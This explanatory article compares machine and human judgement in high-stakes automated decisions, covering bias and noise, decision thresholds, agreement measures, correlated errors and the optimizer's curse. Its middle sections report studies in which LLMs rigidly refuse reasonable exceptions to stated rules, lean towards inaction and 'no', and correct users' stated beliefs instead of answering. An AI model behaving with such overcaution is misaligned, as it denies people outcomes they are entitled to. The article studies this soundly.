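# Consequences of systematic differences between machine and human judgement in high-stakes automated decisions

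## What a systematic difference in judgement is

An automated decision system is a computer program that makes decisions about people or organisations, or influences decisions that people make. Insurers use such programs to assess claims, hospitals to rank patients by urgency, and retailers to order stock. Artificial intelligence (AI) also contributes to foreign-policy advice and the text of laws.

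Systematic divergence is a regular difference between what a machine and competent humans decide on the same kind of case. The definition doesn't assume that either is right. All these systems sometimes disagree with human decision-makers, and an observer can learn little from a single disagreement. A regular difference matters more because it recurs whenever that kind of case comes up, in every institution that runs the same program.

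Two kinds of program matter here, predictive scoring models and large language models (LLMs). A predictive scoring model takes a fixed list of facts about a case and returns a number, usually the estimated probability of some outcome. Developers fit it to records of past cases, and a person or a policy sets the score above which the institution acts. The same facts always produce the same score. An LLM, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. It can return a whole decision in one reply without anyone having specified a cut-off, and the reply can change from one run to the next or with the wording of the request. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports a test of three LLMs on 286 diagnostic cases, each presented with eight combinations of patient race and sex. There were ten significant differences in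 accuracy between demographic groups under a basic prompt, and none under a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Any divergence found in an LLM should therefore be attributed to the model and its instructions together.

### Noise and bias

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a co-author of the book *Noise*, explained to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that errors of judgement have two components. Bias is the average of the errors, and noise is their variability. If one measures total inaccuracy by squaring each error and averaging the squares, the components add up exactly:

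$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Olivier Sibony used a kitchen renovation to illustrate the difference between bias and noise in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*. Everyone underestimates how long the work will take, and the average shortfall is the bias. The estimates also differ from one another, and that spread is the noise.

Noise between professionals can be large. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to vary by about 10% on the same case, but the actual figure was about 55%. At an investment firm that Sibony described, two analysts valuing the same company from the same accounts differed by 44% on average. An organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answer by giving the same case to many employees and comparing their answers (a "noise audit"). Bias is harder to measure because calculating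 an average error requires knowing the right answer.

Noise tends to average out over many independent cases, but bias does not. When an insurer's prices are noisy, some customers pay too much and others too little. The insurer's total comes out about right, but individual customers are still charged the wrong price.

Replacing people with programs changes the mix of random and systematic error. Sibony pointed out that an algorithm has no moods and judges the same case the same way until someone changes the algorithm, but that it may introduce a systematic bias, including one learned from biased human judgements. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes the move to AI as "a shift from idiosyncratic human error toward systematic model error".

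That description suits scoring models better than LLMs. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to the same models at least 30 times and split the errors into bias and variance. The share of error due to variance rose with the length of the models' reasoning, on both science questions and programming tasks. So an LLM can be both noisy and biased. Combining its answers to repeated questions reduces the noise but leaves the bias.

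### Divergence and error

A human baseline is the set of decisions by specified humans against which a machine's decisions are compared. These humans may be experts, officials or lay people, and they may make systematic errors of their own.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct when they decide whether to release defendants. Judges are most likely to release high-risk people when the current charge is minor, and they treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge is serious. A scoring model that gave the charge its proper weight would differ systematically from these judges and improve on them. Rambachan's figure comes from a structural model, so it rests on assumptions about how judges decide, but it is enough to show that a model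 can differ from humans without being mistaken.

The result also depends on which humans are chosen and on the conditions of the comparison. When analysts differ from one another by 44%, a valuation program that differs from one analyst by 30% is not unusual, so it has to be compared with the whole spread. *Man and machine* criticises an experiment in which participants predicted misconduct and learned at once whether they had been right. Working judges don't get this immediate feedback, and they have to work through police reports, victim statements and clinical assessments. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI models, developers should report how many people a human baseline included, what their qualifications were, how they were recruited and what resources they had during the test. Without such details, a claim that a system departs from human judgement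 is hard to interpret.

### Three places where a decision can differ

Deciding a claim for more weeks of physiotherapy involves three judgements. The first is how likely the patient is to recover without it. The second is how to weigh the possible mistakes, since refusing a patient who needs treatment and paying for one who does not are probably not equally bad. The third is how to interpret the rule, which may be that the policy covers whatever is "medically necessary". A machine can match human judgement on two of these and differ on the other.

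Disagreement about weights can look like disagreement about facts. Suppose that missing a sick patient is *k* times as bad as raising a false alarm, and that *p* is the probability that the patient is sick. Acting is the better choice when *p* × *k* is greater than 1 − *p*, which works out as:

$$p > \frac{1}{1+k}$$

The number *k* is called the cost ratio, and the probability above which a decision-maker acts is called the decision threshold. A doctor with a cost ratio of 9 acts above 10%, while a program that weights both mistakes equally acts above 50%. If both put a patient's risk at 30%, the doctor acts and the program does not. They already agree on the size of the risk, so more medical evidence about it would not resolve their disagreement.

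Judges' decisions suggest a way to distinguish faulty estimates of risk from differences in weights. If judges differed only in strictness, the stricter ones would detain the riskiest defendants first. *Man and machine* reports that they do not, which suggests that their estimates are faulty. Rambachan found that an algorithm beat human judges when it replaced only the decisions in which they erred systematically. Whether replacing all their decisions would be better depended on assumptions about policy preferences, and therefore about weights.

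Whether people read the rule is a separate source of difference in their judgements. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) showed this with four invented codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features. One group said whether those features were present in a picture or text, without seeing the rule. Another group read the rule and said whether the picture or text broke it. Each code had 2,000 items, and twenty people in each group judged each item.

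The answers should have matched, because any prohibited feature was a violation, but the people who had read the rule found fewer violations. The gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Models trained on the factual answers found more violations than people did under all four codes. Training on factual labels can therefore make a program differ systematically from people even if every factual label is reasonable, because the program applies the rule "if the feature is present, then it is a violation", and people do not.

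In the same experiment, people who had read the rule were also less likely to report the underlying features, for 11 of the 12 features. What they thought should follow from a fact seems to have affected whether they saw it. The three-way split is useful for locating a disagreement, but human judgement does not happen in three separate steps.

### Four roles for the machine

How a divergence affects the outcome depends on the role an institution gives the system. If the system makes the decision, its divergence affects the outcome directly, whereas a person can overrule a system that only recommends. Giving a person the final decision does not guarantee a better result, however. *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026), a paper on AI support for the academics who oversee peer review, notes studies in which people and AI together decided worse than one of them alone.

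A system that *filters* chooses which applications, patients or reports a person will see. The person may judge those cases well but never see the ones the system wrongly left out. A system that *drafts* supplies text that people adopt, such as a refusal letter or a clause of a bill, and its differences from human judgement appear in the wording. These roles can overlap in practice. If an official accepts every recommendation, a recommending system is in effect deciding, even if the written procedure leaves the decision to the official.

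### A worked example

Suppose that 100,000 people apply for a benefit to which all of them are entitled. Human assessors wrongly refuse 5,000 of them (5%) at random. A machine wrongly refuses only 2,000 (2%), but all 2,000 belong to a group of 2,500 applicants with an unusual medical condition.

| | Human assessors | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals among all 100,000 | 5,000 (5%) | 2,000 (2%) |
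| Among the 2,500 with the condition | about 125 (5%) | 2,000 (80%) |
| Among the other 97,500 | about 4,875 (5%) | 0 |

An office that tracks only its total error rate will record a large improvement. The improvement is real for most applicants, but for people with the condition, the chance of a wrong refusal has risen from one in twenty to four in five.

The error equation divides total error into squared bias and noise. If a wrong refusal counts as an error of 1 and a correct approval as 0, each applicant who faces the human assessors has an average error of 0.05. The squared bias is therefore 0.0025, and the other 0.0475 of the 0.05 total is noise. If the machine always gives the same answer to the same application, it has no noise, and its total of 0.02 is all squared bias. The machine makes fewer errors overall but has eight times as much squared bias.

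This affects how many wrong refusals a second assessment can correct. If a second human assessor independently reviewed every refusal, about six people with the condition would still be without the benefit, whereas running the machine again would refuse the same 2,000 people.

Tests on chest X-rays provide a milder example. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a diagnostic model called CheXzero with three board-certified radiologists on 666 images. The model's overall accuracy matched or exceeded the radiologists', but the rate at which it missed disease differed more between women and men, Black and white patients, and young and old patients than the radiologists' rate did. In a larger collection of images from Boston, the model declared ill patients healthy about 20 percentage points more often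 among women aged 18 to 40 than among women over 80. These tests used public datasets, so they do not show that any patient came to harm, and the errors were spread over large groups rather than concentrated in one small group.

### Are machine mistakes really so strange?

Over a long time, institutions have developed safeguards against human mistakes. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, mention casinos that rotate their dealers, surgical teams that write on the limb before they operate, double-entry bookkeeping and courts of appeal. These safeguards work because human mistakes follow familiar patterns. People err at the edge of their knowledge or when tired, and they often admit that they are unsure. According to Schneier and Sanders, LLMs make mistakes at seemingly random times, on easy subjects as readily as on hard ones, and with full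 confidence. Safeguards designed for human mistakes will therefore miss many LLM mistakes.

The argument contains two separate claims, that machines make mistakes in different cases from humans and that machine mistakes follow no pattern. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared people and LLMs on 400 coloured-grid puzzles. Success rates on individual puzzles correlated only weakly between people and models (0.30 to 0.34) and more strongly between model configurations (0.49 to 0.82). So the models failed on different puzzles from people, but they tended to fail on the same puzzles as each other, which would not be expected if their errors were random. The sample of models is limited, since three of the four configurations were one model at different levels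 of effort.

Machines also make some of the same kinds of mistakes as people. In the same puzzles, both people and models settled on rules that were too simple or that fitted only some of the examples. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) lists repeating widespread human misconceptions among the typical errors of LLMs, as one would expect from systems that learn from human writing. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found that 46 LLMs and 142 people got many of the same everyday questions wrong, although the most accurate models resembled people less because they avoided common human mistakes. Schneier and Sanders concede that LLMs react to small changes in a question much as respondents to opinion polls do.

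A model's agreement with humans is weak reassurance. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi describes an experiment in which 50 people and six LLMs rated the credibility of news sources. The models sometimes reached conclusions similar to people's, but their justifications drew on patterns of language, while people appealed to outside facts and earlier events. Quattrociocchi concludes that LLMs cannot really judge at all. The experiment cannot establish that, but it does give a reason to doubt that a model which agrees with people on ordinary cases will also agree with them on unusual ones. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in Jev, a model for fast, structured decisions. Jev generally avoided the well-known human biases the paper tested,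 but irrelevant numbers and the order of the options swayed it.

Schneier and Sanders's argument does not cover the difficulty created by copied mistakes. When a model repeats an error that most people make, its output matches the human baseline. A human reviewer who shares the misconception will approve the output, and a comparison with human decisions will show it as a success. Only checking the output against a record of what actually happened, where one exists, can expose the error.

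## How machine and human judgement have been found to differ

### Exceptions to a stated rule

LLMs tend to hold to a stated rule in cases where most people would waive it. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral measured this in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2026) with ten short scenarios. Each stated a policy and then described a case that broke it to one of six degrees. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and asks you not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour in the shop costs between $10.01 and $25. In December 2024, 303 people in the United States answered yes or no to all ten scenarios, seeing each scenario at one randomly chosen degree. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta answered the same questions.

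When flour cost 10.01 dollars, one cent over the limit, 92.3% of people bought it anyway. When a family's monthly income was one dollar over the limit for immediate food stamps, 79.1% of people issued them. In most scenarios, the models refused to make such exceptions almost every time. Even when told to reason from virtue ethics, GPT-4o refused to spend the extra cent, calling this "a minor breach of integrity".

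People also responded to the size of the breach. Of those asked about a pizza delivery 15 miles outside the permitted area, 90.6% refused, but 59.6% agreed to deliver 0.01 miles outside it. The models' refusal rates mostly stayed high whatever the size of the breach. Across 60 comparisons, covering ten scenarios with six degrees of breach each, OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60. Anthropic's Claude models did so in 58, Meta's Llama in 55 and Google's Gemini in 48.

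The size of the gap is harder to interpret than its direction. GPT-4o's refusal rate differed from people's by 42.6 percentage points on average, but most of the models ran at temperature zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. If 60% of people answer yes, a program that always gives the same answer will differ from them by 40 points if that answer is yes and by 60 if it is no. Some of the measured gap therefore comes from disagreement among the people, which a model that always gives the same answer cannot reproduce.

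DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues then tried to bring the models' judgements closer to people's. Telling the models to use an ethical theory made little difference. Making GPT-4o-mini reason in steps reduced its average gap only from 45.3 to 40.6 points. Fine-tuning, training a finished model further on new examples, worked much better.

| Average gap from people's refusal rates, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
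|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Trained on people's yes/no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Trained on answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Trained on explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

The paper's abstract describes explanations as critical, but this holds only for GPT-4o. Gemini came closer to human judgement when it was trained on yes/no answers without explanations. The GPT-4o figures also cover only four or five scenarios, because OpenAI's platform rejected the other training sets. The fine-tuned models ran at a higher temperature than the originals, which lets answers vary and could by itself narrow the gap with human judgement. But temperature can't be the whole explanation, because the models trained on yes/no answers were more lenient than the originals even at temperature zero, refusing 54.2% of the time (GPT-4o) and 61.7% (Gemini).

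Whether leniency is an improvement depends on the case. A welfare officer who ignores an income limit is breaking a rule they are paid to apply. The participants were lay people, and DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals may follow policy more closely. The newest of the thirteen models date from 2025, so current models may behave differently.

In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave four models dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare. The models broadly shared human preferences, such as saving more lives, but seemed to apply them more rigidly than people do.

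### Inaction and the word "no"

People often judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Parents who fear a vaccine's side effects more than the disease it prevents may be showing this bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that the bias was stronger in LLMs than in people.

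In their first study, Cheung and colleagues compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people where self-interest conflicted with the common good. Where breaking a moral rule would produce a better result, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. Two further studies, with 474 and 491 participants, found the same preference for inaction. The second of these used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The four models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

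Unlike people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. 404 Media gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on the call rather than help. If an insurer's program behaved like this, its decision on a claim could depend on whether the prompt asked about approving the claim or refusing it.

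Two papers from 2026 tested newer models for these tendencies. For *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a friend is ready to put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, he is waiting for your word, and the question is whether to have him proceed. In the second, he will go ahead unless you stop him, and the question is whether to stop him. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. A model that answers "no" to both has chosen inaction each time, which leaves the deer alive in the first version and lets the friend kill it in the second.

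Larger models did this less often than smaller ones of the same family. The rate fell from 55% to 30% between two sizes of Google's Gemma, from 49% to 11% for Llama 3.1 and from 27% to 17% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5. A few models had the opposite bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose inaction twice in 6% of dilemmas and action twice in 23%, and the figures for the newer Grok 4.3 were 12% and 15%. These rates are probably higher than on ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues had selected cases on which five simulated philosophers disagreed. The average across the main eight models was 30% on the selected dilemmas and 17% on a random sample from the full pool.

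In this test "no" always means doing nothing, so a model that favours the word "no" would appear to favour inaction. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated the possible influences by varying the question, the order of the answers and their labels over 1.35 million trials with ten models. One measure ran from −1, for a model that says "no" both when asked if it approves and when asked if it opposes, to +1, for a model that always says "yes". Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with its reasoning mode off. The word itself accounted for −0.70 of this and its position on the page for −0.21. Switching reasoning on moved the score 0.70 towards zero.

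When GPT-5.6 Luna answered "yes" or "no" without reasoning, it scored only −0.08, so it would have passed an ordinary check. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model showed a lean of +0.42 towards the affirmative. It tended to agree when asked whether it approved and also when asked whether it opposed. The lean was still +0.22 with the most reasoning tested. Claude Sonnet 5 also leaned towards the affirmative.

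So the bias towards answering "no" that Cheung and colleagues reported is weak in some newer models, and others tend to agree instead. Neither 2026 paper tested people on the same questions, so the results show that models have changed or differ from one another, but not that any model now decides as people do.

### A user's belief and a fact

*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun et al., 2025, Nature Machine Intelligence) tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. Some questions stated a belief in the first person and then asked whether the speaker held it. If a user writes "I believe that the capital of Australia is Sydney" and asks "Do I believe that the capital of Australia is Sydney?", the correct answer is yes, even though the belief is false.

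GPT-4o answered 98.2% of such questions correctly when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Newer models in the sample did much better when the false belief belonged to a third person (95%) than when it belonged to the user (62.6%), probably because they were correcting the user instead of answering the question. That would be a problem in a program that takes medical histories, because a doctor needs to know what a patient believes about an illness even when the patient is wrong. Both GPT-4o and R1 now have successors, so the exact figures are dated.

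### Measuring agreement

Comparing refusal rates can hide disagreement about individual cases. A doctor and a program that each refuse 30% of claims may be refusing different claims. Researchers therefore also count how often two deciders agree case by case, and then allow for the agreement that chance alone would produce. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

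Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, if each gave the same overall proportion of yes and no answers but assigned them to cases at random. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose that 50 of 100 claims deserve approval and 50 do not. A doctor and a program each get 80 right, and each makes ten mistakes in either direction. Both approve 50 claims, so chance agreement is 50%. Their kappa depends on whether they fail on the same cases:

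| The 20 errors of each | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Fall on the same 20 claims | 100% | 1.00 |
| Are independent of each other | 68% | 0.36 |
| Fall on 40 different claims | 60% | 0.20 |

In the bottom row, replacing the doctor with the program leaves accuracy at 80% but changes the outcome for 40 claimants. Twenty of them now get a wrong decision where the doctor would have been right, and the reverse is true for the other twenty.

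The correction for chance matters most when one answer is common. If a doctor and a program each approve 95% of claims, they will agree on 90.5% of them by chance (0.95² + 0.05²). If a supplier then advertised 90% agreement with doctors, the kappa would be slightly below zero. The correction hardly matters in one case from Huang's paper, where two models classified decisions that other models had written in free text. The two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of answers, with a kappa of 0.985, which implies that chance agreement was only about 50%.

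### When a difference is noise

A single comparison between a model and people cannot show whether a difference is systematic or random. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, tested this with confidential records of people seeking housing aid in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. Two models small enough to run on the researchers' own computers, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, read questionnaires from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. Each model compared many pairs of households, choosing which of the two should get more intensive help, and an algorithm combined the choices into a ranking. The researchers then repeated the whole procedure.

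Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Llama's rankings from two runs correlated at 0.25 for single adults, 0.13 for families and 0.20 for young people. DeepSeek's figures were 0.48, 0.28 and 0.03. A household near the top of the list in one run could easily be near the bottom in the next. Some of this instability may come from the procedure, since each run compared a random 40% or so of the possible pairs.

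The rankings also had little in common with the scores that St. Louis uses to judge vulnerability. This is weak evidence that the models had different priorities, because rankings that barely match from one run to the next can't closely match anything else. Llama's negative correlation with the main official score is better evidence, because it appeared in both runs and for all three groups, at between −0.07 and −0.20. Although its rankings were very noisy, Llama probably had a slight but consistent tendency to rank households lower when the official score ranked them higher.

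Larger models were more consistent on an easier task. Pokharel and colleagues gave eight of them, including GPT-4, ten pairs of households and asked them to choose between the households in each pair ten times. Most models repeated their choice for a given pair, but they favoured the household in greater need in some pairs and the one with better prospects in others. Lay people in an earlier experiment had been inconsistent in a similar way.

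### Where the differences come from

Researchers have shown that changing only the wording of a prompt can change a model's answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected the models' moral choices. They concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgements of LLMs do not hold. This is a serious problem for any comparison of models with people that used only one prompt format.

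Better prompts do not reliably remove differences between machine and human judgement. When Lee and colleagues asked models to think step by step, the average rate of choosing inaction twice fell from 30% to 14%, but the rate of choosing action twice rose from 6% to 14%. Asking models to give a first answer and then argue against it made the bias towards inaction worse, at 40%. In the exception experiments, new instructions barely changed the refusal rates.

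Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 with and without tuning, the training that turns a model of raw text into a chatbot. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the chatbot version showed both the preference for inaction and the preference for "no". The untuned version showed neither, and nor did Centaur, a version trained on people's answers in psychology experiments. This suggests that chatbot tuning is the source of both preferences, at least in Llama. But such tuning combines several kinds of training, so the comparison does not show that human ratings in particular are responsible. One conjecture is that raters reward cautious answers and models learn caution from them.

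Training text may be a more general cause. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that LLMs reproduce the most frequent patterns in the text they learn from. That fits the finding that models repeat human misconceptions, but it explains the two biases in Llama less well, because the untuned version learned from the same text and did not show them.

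Missing context is the least tested of the proposed causes. People who read the flour scenario know without being told that a friend is unlikely to mind about a cent. A model may refuse because nothing in the prompt indicates that the limit is approximate. The exception experiments cannot settle this, because they gave people and models the same text and did not vary the amount of background. However, models trained on people's explanations in one scenario also became more lenient in others, where those explanations supplied no relevant facts. This counts against a simple lack of knowledge. The models probably already knew that a cent is a trivial sum, and the training changed how much weight they gave that fact.

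## How a small difference adds up over many decisions

Suppose an insurer decides 100,000 claims a year. A random error of about 1,000 dollars on each claim would typically leave the yearly total off by about 300,000 dollars, because most overpayments and underpayments cancel. An error of 10 dollars in the same direction on every claim would leave it off by 1 million dollars. So the size of a difference in a single case is a poor guide to its total effect, which depends on whether errors in different cases share a cause and on what the institution does with the program's scores.

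### Errors that share a cause

Errors cancel only if they are unrelated. An error correlation of 0 means that the error on one claim gives no information about the error on another, and a correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together. If every error has standard deviation *s* (roughly, its typical size) and every pair of errors has correlation *r*, the average error over *n* claims has this variance, which is the square of its standard deviation:

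$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

*Hear Both Sides* (2026), a paper on LLMs that debate with one another, derives the formula by adding one term for each item and one for each ordered pair of items, then dividing the sum by *n*². As *n* grows, the contribution of the *n* single terms shrinks towards zero, but that of the *n*(*n* − 1) pair terms hardly changes. The variance therefore never falls below *r* × *s*², however many claims the insurer handles.

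With *s* at 1,000 dollars and *n* at 100,000 claims, the formula gives:

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the yearly total | Independent claims that would average out equally well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 million dollars | 100,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1.05 million dollars | about 9,100 |
| 0.01 | 10 million dollars | about 100 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be too small to notice in any two claims, but it makes the total about 30 times less predictable. *Hear Both Sides* notes that *r* can be the average over all pairs, so the correlations don't have to be equal. Suppose the claims fall into 100 kinds of 1,000 each, and the program makes the same error on every claim of a kind but unrelated errors on different kinds. Most pairs are then unrelated, but the average correlation is about 0.01, so the total is again uncertain by 10 million dollars.

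*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) splits each error into a shared part and an individual part. When *r* is 0.01, the shared part has a typical size of 100 dollars. The insurer doesn't know before installing the program whether this part will favour the company or the claimants. Once the program is running, a part shared by all claims is a bias, because it has the same fixed value for every claim.

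Any bias that the insurer already knew about is additional. Over *n* claims, a constant bias of *b* dollars per claim adds *n* × *b* to the total, while independent noise adds about *s* × √*n*. The bias exceeds the noise once *n* is greater than (*s*/*b*)². If *s* is 1,000 dollars, this happens after 100 claims for a bias of 100 dollars, after 10,000 claims for a bias of 10 dollars, and after a million claims for a bias of 1 dollar.

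The correlation of 0.01 is an illustration, not a measurement from any insurer. Correlation can also be negligible. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Arena, where people compare different chatbots' answers, and found that allowing for correlation between votes on the same prompt barely changed the variance. But few prompts came up more than once, so there was little such correlation to find, and the check could not detect a preference that voters shared across all prompts.

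The formula also applies to repeated answers from one model. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as the formula predicts for *r* = 0. Several models judging one case are usually less independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine LLM judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

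### Scores near a high threshold

Many institutions accept everyone above a certain score. If the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and a program scores one group 0.2 standard deviations too low, the damage depends on where the threshold lies. For 100,000 members of that group, the numbers are:

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the mean | Accepted with correct scores | Accepted with the error | Share of acceptances lost |
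|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 (50%) | 42,100 (42%) | 16% |
| 1 | 15,900 (16%) | 11,500 (12%) | 27% |
| 2 | 2,280 (2.3%) | 1,390 (1.4%) | 39% |
| 3 | 135 (0.14%) | 69 (0.07%) | 49% |

As the threshold moves outwards, the curve falls more steeply relative to its height, so the same small shift removes a larger share of the people above the threshold. But the number of people who lose a place falls from about 7,900 to 66. The highest threshold will therefore look worst if a report gives only the ratio between groups, and almost harmless if it gives only the number of people.

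The same error can also sharply increase refusals when an institution accepts nearly everyone. If an insurer refuses the lowest-scoring 2.3% of claims, a group whose claims the program scores 0.2 standard deviations too low will have 3.6% refused. The group's refusals rise by more than half, although its acceptances fall by just over 1%.

Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, derived a general formula for the ratio *D* between two groups' chances of selection. At high thresholds it grows roughly as

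$$D \propto e^{t\,\rho\,\Delta}$$

where *t* is the threshold, *Δ* is the gap between the groups' average true risk in standard deviations, and *ρ* runs from 0 to 1 and expresses how closely the score follows true risk. A more accurate score produces a larger ratio, because random errors let some members of the lower-scoring group through and accuracy removes those errors. For log-normal scores, which include a few very large values, the ratio grows more slowly, as a power of the threshold. With a gap of 0.2 and a perfectly accurate score, doubling the threshold then multiplies the ratio by only about 1.15. The figures for three standard deviations in the table above therefore depend heavily on the assumption of normal scores.

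Moon and colleagues tested the formula on records of 583 families from a Toronto child welfare agency and of about 135,000 breast cancer patients in the United States. In both, the ratio between groups rose as places became scarcer, though the small number of families made the Toronto figures erratic. They studied accuracy by adding random noise to the existing scores rather than by comparing better and worse models in use.

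A larger ratio may be justified. In the cancer data, the predicted risk of dying of the disease within five years averaged 41.8% for Black patients and 32.5% for white patients. If those predictions are right, a ranking that sends more Black patients to scarce treatment reflects their greater need. An error in the scores would produce the same ratio, so only outside evidence about patients' actual risk can show whether the gap is real.

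*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) provides another example, using census data to model a screening system that raises an alert when a person matches enough attributes on a list. Asian and Pacific Islander men matched 3.68 attributes on average and Black women 1.49, a 2.5-fold difference. With a threshold of three matches, the men's rate of false alerts was 4.1 times the women's (69.6% against 16.9%). The ratio rose to 30 with a threshold of six and 107 with a threshold of seven. The ratio of 107 is unreliable because it implies that only one of the 1,399 Black women in the data triggered an alert. The ratio of 30 is somewhat more reliable, since it implies that nine did.

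### Choosing the best of many

An institution may choose only the option with the highest score, such as one supplier or one job candidate, instead of accepting everyone above a threshold. The winner will usually turn out worse than its score indicated, even if the scores are right on average, because options whose scores are too high by chance are more likely to win. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler.

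Suppose the true values of 100 options and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring option has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of that 3.5 is error. The top-scoring option therefore has an expected true value of about 1.8, compared with 2.5 for the option that is actually best.

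The overstatement grows slowly as the number of options increases. Afrin and Shihab proved that if the errors don't have heavy tails, the expected overstatement among *K* options is at most √(2*v* log *K*), where *v* is the variance of the errors. Going from 100 options to 10,000 raises this limit by about 40%.

The curse is weaker when the options really differ in value. If three options are equally good, the winner's score is on average 0.85 standard deviations of error too high. According to Smith and Winkler's correction to their 2007 paper, the expected overstatement falls to 0.54 when the options' true values lie one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they lie three apart. The paper originally gave 0.22 for a gap of one standard deviation, so it understated how much the curse persists.

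The usual remedy is to move every score towards the value one would have expected before seeing it, and to move unreliable scores further. In the example with 100 options, this means halving each score, which makes the forecast for the winner right on average but doesn't change the winner. The choice can change when some scores are less reliable than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which ten boxes hold gold coins, and each has a label estimating the number. One label reads 50 and is accurate to within a coin or so. The other nine may be off by as much as 19, and the highest of them reads 60. Those nine boxes all hold 45 coins, so the box marked 50 is the best choice.

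This remedy does not remove a systematic error, which favours the same kind of supplier or candidate every time, whereas random errors favour no particular kind over many choices. Suppose that, in the example above, the program overrates half of the options by 0.5. If it chooses between one overrated option and one other, it picks the overrated one about 60% of the time. With fifty of each, it picks an overrated option about 70% of the time, because a small advantage matters more among the highest scores. Halving all the scores does not change these percentages.

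Afrin and Shihab point out that a bias that raises every option's score equally doesn't change which option wins, although it would matter if the institution used a fixed threshold. Errors that differ between options do affect the choice, and averaging the scores of several models doesn't remove errors the models share. Agreement between the models can't reveal these errors either. Afrin and Shihab proved that the same set of scores is compatible with different combinations of true quality and shared error, so an institution needs evidence besides the scores to tell these apart.

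LLMs can be strongly biased by arbitrary details such as the order of a list. *Fragile preferences* reports tests in which models chose between pairs of job candidates. GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in its favoured position 93.6% of the time when both had the same gender, and 92.8% of the time when their genders differed. Its preference for women was much weaker, at 54.8%. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B also favoured one position. All three models are now old, but the example shows how an error unrelated to the candidates can favour particular people. If an employer lists applicants alphabetically, people with certain surnames will benefit in every round.

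### When the effects disappear

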